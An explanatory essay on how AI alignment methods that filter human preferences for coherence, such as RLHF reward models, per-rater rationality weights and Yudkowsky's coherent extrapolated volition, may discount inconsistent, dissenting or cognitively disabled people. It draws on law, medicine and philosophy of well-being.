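# Who is excluded when AI alignment filters human preferences for coherence

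## What does it mean to filter preferences for coherence?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, and many of its methods begin by collecting evidence of what people want. That evidence is messy because people contradict themselves, change their minds and answer questions they have never thought about. Designers therefore often look for preferences that are consistent, stable or well informed, or ask what people would want if they reasoned better. A *preference* here is a ranking of one option over another, shown in a choice, a rating or a statement. *Coherence* is consistency among preferences. A *coherence filter* is any step that removes, discounts or replaces preferences because they are inconsistent or out of line with others. Such a step may be harmless, or it may give some people less say than others over how AI systems behave.

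### How an AI system learns what people want

*Value learning* means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) pointed out that "what people want" can mean several things, including their literal instructions, the intentions behind them, and the preferences their behaviour reveals. Many different goals can fit the same behaviour, so even revealed preferences, which look the most objective of these, need interpretation. Someone who walks past the gym every day may dislike exercise, or may want to exercise and keep failing. To choose between those readings, a designer has to assume something about how rational the person is, and so adopts a view about coherence before filtering any preferences.

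For chatbots the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence:

1. Engineers train a language model on good answers that people have written.
2. *Raters*, the people whose judgements serve as training data, compare answers from the model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score.
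3. The engineers train the language model further, so that it produces answers with high scores without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Raters compare answers because comparing two is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, in which somebody asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date.

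The standard formula for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each answer gets a single score, which works well if the raters' choices could have come from a single ranking, but often they could not have.

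Developers now also use feedback from other AI systems and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. But human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

### A cycle, a reversal and a change of answer

A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box A to box B because A has the nicer red ball and she likes the other balls equally. She prefers B to C because of the green ball, and C to A because of the blue one. Each comparison is sensible, but together they form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* uses this example to show how an ordinary person could end up with a cycle by attending to a different feature each time.

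Philosophers who think cyclic preferences are irrational usually appeal to the *money pump*, the subject of Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp C to A, B to C, and A to B, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument works only if she values every swap at some positive sum and keeps weighing stamps against money in the same way however much she has already paid. Critics reject that assumption, so although the money pump shows that cyclic preferences can be expensive, it does not settle whether they are a mistake.

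A reward model cannot represent the shopper's cycle, because three scores cannot form a loop in which each is higher than the next. If we fit the formula above to one choice from each pair in the cycle, the best fit gives all three options the same score, so the model treats her as indifferent even though she had a definite preference in each pair.

A change of wording can also reverse a preference. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the 152 students told that 200 people "will be saved" under the safe programme, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. Of the 155 told that 400 people "will die" under that same programme, 22% chose it. Because these were separate groups, the experiment does not identify any individual who reversed,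 but if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so this inconsistency should not be treated as a mark of poor education.

Individual reversals also appear in alignment data. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. In about 29% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

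The remaining kind of inconsistency is answering the same question differently at different times, such as calling a joke offensive one Monday and inoffensive the next. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had raters label short texts, for instance as offensive or not, and label the same texts again two weeks later. The raters gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the figure for ordinary texts may well be higher. Only 16 people completed both rounds, but all of them changed a good share of their answers. The most consistent rater repeated 81.5% of them and the least consistent 67.5%.

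An unstable answer may be a *non-attitude*, an answer given without any underlying opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the term to a PRISM rater who scored an identical exchange ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This case seems different, because the same person can find a neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next, and both reactions reflect something the person values. A filter based only on the size of the gap between scores would treat the two raters alike.

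### Consistency within a person and agreement between people

All of these examples compare one person's preferences with each other. Writers on AI also call a group "coherent" when its members want the same thing. I use a separate word for that, *agreement*, because a person's preferences can be perfectly consistent even if nobody else shares them.

Abercrombie and colleagues cross the two measures to get four cases:

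| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each rater repeats their own answers** | Settled but differing points of view | A straightforward question |
| **Raters change their own answers** | An ambiguous or difficult question, or careless work | Shared errors, or a change of values across the whole group |

The top left cell matters most for exclusion. People there are consistent in their own judgments but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, raters scored how similar pairs of AI responses were. Their scores were highly stable when the researchers showed them a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed. But agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

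Abercrombie and colleagues expected the bottom right cell, where raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, to be nearly empty. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a case close to this. Two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. In the second round, their scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. Perhaps both had come to read the scale in the same way between rounds.

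The table works better as vocabulary than as a diagnostic tool. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked two experts to mark which texts were ambiguous and which were matters of opinion, the experts' labels did not match the table's cells, and the experts barely agreed with each other. Also, no test of consistency can detect a disagreement in which raters interpret the same term differently but each apply their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

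Which raters a filter excludes therefore depends on the test it uses. A rater with an unusual but settled view passes a test of consistency but fails a test of agreement. A rater who wavers between two popular answers may fail the first test and pass the second. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people disagree about harm in systematic ways, and took this as evidence that aligning AI only with what people agree on has limits.

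### Idealization

Some proposals go beyond choosing among people's actual preferences and replace them with the preferences people would have if they were better informed, more rational or more reflective. This is called *idealization*. In Gabriel's version, the AI system does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *extrapolated volition* is a related but more ambitious idea. It refers to what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown in ways they endorse.

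The motive for filtering preferences is easy to sympathize with, because people choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction. They also form *adaptive preferences*, which are preferences shaped by restricted options. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a hard life with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and ask for little. An AI system that took such a person's requests at face value would help preserve those conditions. But Gabriel also notes that aligning a system with informed preferences requires somebody to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show, and observation alone cannot determine what the correction should be. The filter would also let some harmful preferences through, because a well-informed and clear-headed person can still want to hurt somebody.

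### Removal, discounting and replacement

A coherence filter can exclude a person in three ways, all of them familiar from daily life.

*Removal* drops the person's input. For example, a hotel might survey its guests and throw away every form on which someone ticked both "very satisfied" and "would never return".

*Discounting* keeps the input but gives it less weight. Suppose four friends are choosing a restaurant, and one of them changes her mind every time, so the others now give her suggestions less weight. In AI training, an algorithm can do the same by estimating a *reliability weight* for each rater, a number that determines how much the rater's judgements count.

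*Replacement* substitutes what a person supposedly would have wanted for the preference they expressed. For example, a dinner guest asks for more cake, and his wife tells the host that he would refuse it if he remembered what his doctor said. Idealization makes this kind of substitution as a matter of principle.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend removing or discounting responses that they class as non-attitudes ("Exclude or downweight"). Removal, discounting and replacement also differ in how easily an outsider could notice them. Anyone with the original list of participants can count the people a filter removed. Discounted people are still in the dataset, so a head count will look representative even if the weights are badly skewed. Replacement is the hardest to notice because the record holds a preference under the person's name, and only that person could say that it is wrong.

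### When exclusion is systematic

Every filter loses something, but the loss is not necessarily unfair. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, 100 belong to a minority. A filter that drops a tenth of the raters at random leaves, on average, 810 majority raters and 90 minority raters, so the minority still makes up 10% of the pool. A filter that drops 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority leaves 855 and 60, and the minority's share falls to about 6.6%. The second filter's exclusion is *systematic* because a rater's chance of being dropped depends on their group or viewpoint.

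Filtering raters for consistency can work against a viewpoint without singling out any group that researchers can identify. When Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters at the median for inconsistency, the more consistent half scored requests as more harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. A consistency filter would therefore have shifted the result towards a stricter view of harm. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, though the researchers could not rule out small effects.

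### Why law and medicine are relevant

Doctors and courts have long had to decide whose choices count, and they have terms for this. *Mental capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision, as judged by a clinician or court. *Legal capacity* is the standing to have one's decisions recognized in law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), distinguishes the two and holds that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking legal capacity away. *Substituted judgement* means deciding for someone by asking what that person would have chosen. *Supported decision-making* means helping a person form and express their own decision.

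The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the task under substituted judgement as reconstructing what a patient would have wanted "if the patient had decision-making capacity". In alignment, Gabriel's formula for informed preferences has almost the same form.

Doctors began to need a test of capacity only in the second half of the twentieth century, when they started asking patients for informed consent and had to determine who could give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision-Making Capacity*, a doctor who wrongly finds that a patient has capacity fails to protect someone who needs protection, while a doctor who wrongly finds that a patient lacks it takes away that person's power to direct their own life. The law has wrongly denied capacity to whole groups of people. The UN Committee lists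 women, particularly upon marriage, and ethnic minorities among those who have lost legal capacity through prejudice, and adds that people with disabilities are still the group to whom legal systems most often deny it.

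## How does an ideal of informed, coherent wishes treat people who do not fit it?

Extrapolated volition is the most ambitious form of idealization. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the aim engineers should choose if they could give any aim at all to an AI system far more capable than any human. He did not trust programmers, himself included, to write a list of moral principles that nobody would later regret. Instead, the system would predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Nobody has built such a system. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky wrote for, the idea suits only people who are already extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals. The proposal is still useful here because Yudkowsky specified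 how much a confused wish should count.

### Volition and decision

In Yudkowsky's example, a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky lists many ways a helper who knows this could respond, including opening both boxes so Fred can look, handing him box B, and destroying box A. Fred can get his diamond in each of these cases, but only opening the boxes leaves the decision with him. Handing him box B replaces his decision, though in a mild way that he would probably be glad of.

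Only one fact separates the real Fred from the informed Fred, but Yudkowsky then widens the gap. He makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what the code of a superintelligent system should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Those years could go differently and produce Freds who wrote different programs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. He does not answer, but he thinks today's Fred still has relevant wishes, such as not wanting anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he does not know what either is.

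The idealized Fred knows more, thinks faster, is closer to the person he wishes he were, and has grown up further in the company of other people. Much of the moral improvement comes from his wish to be a better person. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

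Idealizing someone's wishes has to start from something in the real person, such as a belief that a fact could correct or a view of who they would like to become. Someone with a severe cognitive disability may have strong likes and dislikes but no view of who they would like to become. Adding facts will then achieve little, so the idealization has to add the abilities needed to understand them, which makes it doubtful that the result is still the same person.

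### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky needed some way to express how far to trust an extrapolation. He offered three measures, which he described as ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. You may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out today.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you did not get one, your wish is muddled.
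- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree with it. At medium distance you would need a long education first. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

The distance of an extrapolated wish depends on how much the actual person can understand. For example, a woman who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth might be unable to follow an explanation of what a bank account is. Almost anything an educated version of her would conclude about money is distant from her, even if most adults would find it obvious. Yudkowsky wants distance to reduce the influence of an extrapolated wish, so the wishes of her idealized self would carry little weight. That is reassuring if that self is really somebody else, but it also means that idealization, which is supposed to help people get what they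 would want, has the least to offer someone who needs a lot of help.

Yudkowsky would stop extrapolating much earlier between human beings. He thinks we should not act on a friend's supposed volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should respect his decision. Yudkowsky accepts exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions. This rule protects Fred, but someone who cannot follow the argument is in no position to reject it and so does not get the same veto.

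### How 10% of humanity could offset 60%

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" mainly to mean agreement between people, but his measure also takes account of consistency within each person. Coherence rises as more people agree, feel more strongly and have a more settled philosophy, and it falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

In his illustration, 60% of humanity lean mildly and confusedly one way, while 10% feel strongly and clearly the other way. The 10% might be enough to offset the 60%. He gives no formula. On the simplest reading, which multiplies the number of people by a weight for each, the two sides balance when

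$$60 \times w_{\text{muddled}} = 10 \times w_{\text{clear}},$$

so each person in the smaller group must count for at least six in the larger one. This is discounting, and being in the majority does not protect anyone from it.

However, the example changes two things at once, because the 60% have wishes that are both muddled and mild. Many people would accept that strong feelings should count for more. If sixty villagers would quite like music in the square and ten would lose sleep because of it, few of us would decide by numbers alone. The objectionable part is the separate rule that muddled wishes count for less. Under that rule, a group whose members contradicted themselves would have less say than another group that cared just as much.

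The discount may affect fewer people than it first appears, because Yudkowsky measures muddle after the extrapolation. For example, many of the students whose choices depended on the wording in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment might settle on one answer if they saw both versions together. The discount would then apply to people who remain torn however much they learn.

Spread partly measures the ignorance of whoever is predicting, because it includes uncertainty from causes that are "deterministic but unknown". If the system understands some kinds of mind less well than others, the wishes of people with those minds will look scattered and lose influence, even if those people know exactly what they want. Yudkowsky also suggested that an approximate extrapolation might leave out most of the fine detail of individuals, because the detail might only add spread or fail to match the rest of humanity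 closely enough to matter. This omission could most disadvantage people with very unusual wishes.

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is to require less agreement to block an action than to take one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. Muddle, spread and distance weaken objections too, but they weaken calls for action faster. So the 10% in his example can block something more easily than they can impose it. This helps people who want to be left alone more than it helps a group that needs the system to do something particular for it.

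Giving weight to strength of feeling can protect minorities, as Arbital illustrates with vegans. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a bargaining rule under which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The expected loss from a 1% chance of hell is then as large as the whole gain from heaven, so the 1% could demand control of everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from that rule.

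### Infants, brain damage, Alzheimer's disease and autism

Yudkowsky's main reason for combining people's wishes is that giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead would be irreversible. Separate individuals could not redesign the rules that divide them, whereas humanity acting together could still decide to let individuals go their separate ways.

He then turns to infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. If the system extrapolated each of them purely as an individual, he writes, they might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", as the other 95% of humanity understands rescue. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, an idea that comes from the child's parents and genes. Yudkowsky feared that respecting individual volition literally would turn infants into "autistic super-infants", and he later imagines committed individualists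 who would give "infants and autistics" their own private universes.

He thinks the majority's extrapolated wishes may decide what happens to such people. For example, humanity might define an acceptable range of starting minds and require every mind outside it to grow into one inside it, much as a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing where to go next. He does not treat this as obviously right. A later civilization might prefer to let unusual minds go their own way, and he says he should not be the one to decide.

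Majority prejudice is only part of the difficulty, because a system that took a baby's present wants as final would do the baby terrible harm. But the cases Yudkowsky groups together differ in whether the idealized person is still the same person. An infant will normally grow into someone with the missing abilities. Someone with Alzheimer's disease used to have them, and a relative making a substituted judgement would look to that earlier life. The same is true of an adult after a brain injury, although he may live for decades with wishes his earlier self never had. For someone with a severe intellectual disability from birth, there is no earlier or later stage of life when she had these abilities, so her idealized self would have to be invented.

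Autism fits the group badly, because many autistic adults explain and defend their own preferences in public and don't need anyone to invent a more articulate self for them. An autistic man who prefers to spend most of his time alone may still prefer it after learning every relevant fact. If idealization replaced that wish with a wish for more company, it would move him towards the majority's preference while treating the result as his own.

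Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about being kind. The other 80% might vote to disenfranchise the kind minority, which he called "a real possibility" under his proposal. The same vote could go against any group the majority cared little about. When a questioner objected, Yudkowsky asked whether a small minority's idea of inalienable rights should have power over everyone else. The questioner replied that it should have power only over the minority themselves. Yudkowsky still declined to write any rights into the starting rules, saying that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong. He offered a "Last Judge", a person who might review the predicted outcome and be able to stop the system but not steer it. The minority's protection would then depend on whether the judge noticed what was happening to them and cared enough to stop it.

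### When wishes do not converge

Yudkowsky also replies that the system should act only where extrapolated wishes converge. Elsewhere it should keep options open, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Arbital's example is that the system should prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

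The same entry covers a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. Refusing to help her until her preferences make sense would be absurd. We could offer all three and see which she takes, find out which she enjoys most, or let her choose and make sure that none of the food is poisonous. We could also ask what she would want us to do if she understood that her preferences were circular. Only this last option requires her to grasp an abstract idea. The others would work just as well for someone with a severe cognitive disability, and none of them depends on what an idealized, consistent version of the person would want.

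Bill Hibbard, another early writer on AI safety, doubted that wishes would converge at all. He argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that any prediction gives a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. The system would then do nothing, while other people built superintelligent AI by other methods. Doing nothing also disadvantages people who depend on others. If the system leaves a disabled man's living arrangements undecided, whoever controls them now keeps that control.

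Hibbard found Yudkowsky inconsistent about how a system would recognize what people want. Yudkowsky mocked proposals based on expressions of happiness, because a system might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. But he expected his own system to change the rules if people screamed. Hibbard preferred to combine everyone's happiness and unhappiness, give unhappiness more weight, and keep the AI interacting with people instead of computing a final answer in advance. His approach has an advantage for people who cannot speak or argue, since pleasure and distress are often the best evidence of what they want.

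Yudkowsky said the paper was out of date within two days. He decided that he had confused a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved his rules about coherence and influence to the second category because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt. It would therefore be unfair to treat the 60% and 10% as a finished voting rule. But the extra weight given to "no" belongs to the same set of rules, so anyone who dismisses the reduced weight for muddled wishes as obsolete should not rely on that protection either.

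### Would the informed self be the same person?

Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. J. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that different ways of presenting the same facts move people differently. There may therefore be no single answer to what a fully informed person would want. For someone who understands pictures but few words, the choice of presentation could determine the answer.

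Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), is better suited to people with disabilities. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want, which is to drink clear fluids. This matters because an informed self has different needs from the actual person. A version of the woman described earlier with no disability and a full education might want to study law, but that would not show what is good for the actual woman. For the actual woman, she might want familiar food and regular visits from her sister.

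But the adviser may not be able to know what her life is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that the experience of some lives depends on not having known other ways of living. An adviser who has experienced modern city life cannot also know how it feels to have lived only in a traditional Amish community. Sobel added that an adviser with vastly greater abilities might see an ordinary human life as many of us see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. He meant this as a problem for everyone's idealized self, but it is less fanciful for disabled people, because people without their disabilities already make such judgements about them.

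Connie Rosati came closest to a direct answer in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate many kinds of life, a person would need traits that she does not have. Once she had them, her opinions might no longer carry any authority for her former self. If so, imagining a woman without her lifelong cognitive disability may produce an adviser who is a stranger to her. Railton's approach could survive this, because a stranger can still give good advice. But the adviser would then be something like a well-informed guardian, and could not claim to speak as the woman herself.

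Even a person without a disability can have an idealized self whose values they do not share. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagined his own extrapolation. He wants to be more altruistic, and the more altruistic Armstrong wants to care about animals, then all living things, then objects too. The final version, upset that living things eat one another and damage valuable rocks, decides to destroy all life. Each version approves of the next. Armstrong did not think this outcome was inevitable, but he wanted his original values to prevail in any large conflict with the extrapolated ones.

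Gabriel's informed preferences require much less change to the person, because he asks only what someone would want if they were rational and informed. In the example of the boxes, Fred is plainly the same man after he learns one more fact. But making someone with a severe cognitive disability "rational" may already require most of the changes that worried Rosati.

Some economists question whether anyone has an idealized self to find. When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists often try to recover their true preferences by removing the effects of error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification" in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that we have no psychological grounds for believing in this agent. For example, a cafeteria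 customer might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory and reasoning, he might still want whichever he sees first, in which case there would be no error to remove.

If they are right, a muddled preference does not necessarily have a clear one underneath it. The woman with an intellectual disability and the cafeteria customer are then in a similar position, since neither has a hidden, consistent self who knows better. Their argument does not apply to Fred, who was only wrong about where the diamond was, and correcting a false belief is easier to defend than correcting an inconsistency.

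### What OpenAI asks of its models

A small version of Fred's problem comes up every day in chatbot use. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, says that models need to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. That could invite idealization, but the Spec limits it by stating that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

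The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, it can mention that they may regret it. But even if it can guess what the user would conclude after reflection, it should not act as though they had already reached that conclusion. In Fred's case, it would tell him about box B and leave the choice to him. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule for friends much more than his plan for a superintelligence.

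The Spec also limits how a model may use a user's history. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model also should not treat a one-time request made in a particular situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Someone who asks for one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday should therefore get what they asked for on Friday, within the Spec's other rules, with no penalty for inconsistency. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

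Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because its author can read the warning, calm down and decide. A harder case is a woman with dementia who asks for help with a letter to her husband, when her earlier conversations with the model show that he died ten years ago. Telling her that he is dead would give her relevant information, but she may grieve as if for the first time and then forget. Under the passage on paternalism, the model should not decide for itself what she really wants, but the reflection the passage recommends depends on abilities that she is losing.

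## How do training methods discount inconsistent or dissenting raters?

When engineers train a model on human judgements, they choose formulas that determine how much each rater's answers count. Some formulas treat a rater's inconsistent answers as noise, which can make the rater seem to care less than they do. Others score raters by how often they agree with the others, which can make someone with an unusual view seem careless.

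### The noisy-choice model

The Bradley-Terry-Luce formula lets people pick the answer they like less some of the time, but it makes everyone equally prone to doing so. Researchers who want to allow for differences add a number, $b$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

Here $u(A)$ is how much a person values option A, and $b$ measures how closely the person's choices follow their values. Someone with a $b$ of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very high $b$ almost always picks the option they value more. $b$ is usually called *rationality*, but anything that makes choices less predictable lowers it. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) mentions expertise, focus and intelligence as factors. As in the original formula, mistakes are more likely when two options are close in value.

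As a simplified illustration, suppose Maria and Tom both prefer polite answers (A) to blunt ones (B), and care equally about the difference. Maria picks the polite answer 90% of the time. Tom is often tired when he does this work, and picks it 60% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

$$b\,(u(A) - u(B)) = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P},$$

which is 2.197 for Maria and 0.405 for Tom. Their choices reveal only this product. Tom could be a steady person who hardly cares or an unsteady person who cares a great deal, and he would choose polite answers 60% of the time either way.

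A designer who assumes the same $b$ for both will conclude that Tom cares only 18% as much as Maria (0.405 divided by 2.197). A designer who gives Tom a $b$ that is 18% of Maria's will correctly conclude that they care equally, but has to find Tom's $b$ some other way. The designer could test him on questions with known answers, such as sums, and assume that he is as steady about politeness as he is about arithmetic.

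More flexible models have a similar problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model that gives each response an average value and a spread, multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number changes none of the choice probabilities. As a remedy, it proposes collecting a different kind of evidence, about whether each response meets two fixed standards.

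### When everyone shares one b

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) write in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that almost all deployed systems assume a single typical person gave all the feedback. They point out that three influential projects made this assumption even though their raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

*PEBS* (2026) explains that standard training drops the raters' identities and fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. It therefore calculates no separate figures for Maria and Tom, and the result describes an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool.

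This matters most when people want different things. Suppose Tom actually prefers blunt answers as strongly as Maria prefers polite ones, but is still unsteady and picks the blunt answer only 60% of the time. If each of them judges 100 pairs, Maria casts 90 votes for politeness and Tom casts 40, which is 65% of the total. The model will learn to be polite. Since Maria and Tom care equally, a fair result would be a tie, and Maria wins only because she is steadier. Four people like Tom would be needed to balance one Maria. That ratio is not far from the six to one in Yudkowsky's example of a muddled majority, even though no one here has written a rule against muddled wishes.

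Uneven attention can also distort what the model learns about one person. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, the standard fit can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection. For example, a rater likes A slightly more than B, and likes both much more than C. She picks A over B 55% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. With full attention she would pick A over C 92% of the time, but she makes those comparisons at the end of her shift, when she is tired, and picks A only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the standard fit ranks options by how often they win overall. A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so the fit ranks B first, although she prefers A. If she had been equally tired throughout, the gaps between the options would have shrunk but their order would have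 stayed the same.

### Whom the system asks

Giving Tom his own $b$ corrects the arithmetic, but his preferences are still more expensive to measure. The information that one answer provides about the difference in value is

$$b^2\,P(1 - P).$$

If the difference in value between two options is 1 for both Maria and Tom, Maria's answer provides 0.434 units of information and Tom's provides 0.039. Tom would have to judge about 11 times as many pairs for the designer to know his preference as precisely as Maria's. For options that are almost tied, he would have to judge about 29 times as many.

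Some algorithms use this measure to decide whom to ask. Because feedback is expensive, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a system that chooses the question and the rater together. At each step it calculates how much each available pairing would improve its current estimates, uses the best one, and updates the estimates. They also let a rater's $b$ vary by subject, since someone may know a lot about law and little about music. For the same reason, an arithmetic test may not reveal Tom's $b$ for politeness. An algorithm like this would ask Maria to choose between polite and blunt answers.

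However, it would not always ask the steadiest person. Liu and his co-authors prove that the rater with the highest $b$ is not necessarily the most informative, and Barnett and colleagues had already explained why. If a perfectly rational person always chooses A, we learn that A is better but not by how much, which we could estimate from how often a less consistent person slips. In the formula above, the most informative answers come from a person who picks the better option about 92% of the time. If Maria and Tom cared three times as much about politeness, Maria would pick the polite answer 99.9% of the time and Tom 77%, and each of Tom's answers would be more informative than four of hers.

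Barnett and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 21 raters who compared restaurants, with values of $b$ spread evenly from 0 to 4. Choosing the most informative rater at each step produced more accurate estimates than always choosing the most rational one. The algorithm tended to start with high-$b$ raters to establish which features people liked, then move to lower-$b$ raters to establish how much they liked them. It therefore does consult people like Tom, but it uses his mistakes to measure a preference he is assumed to share with Maria, which does not help him if he wants something else.

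Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of raters' rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system relying on biased estimates might ask some groups for feedback too rarely. They suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and putting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

### Mistakes and disagreements

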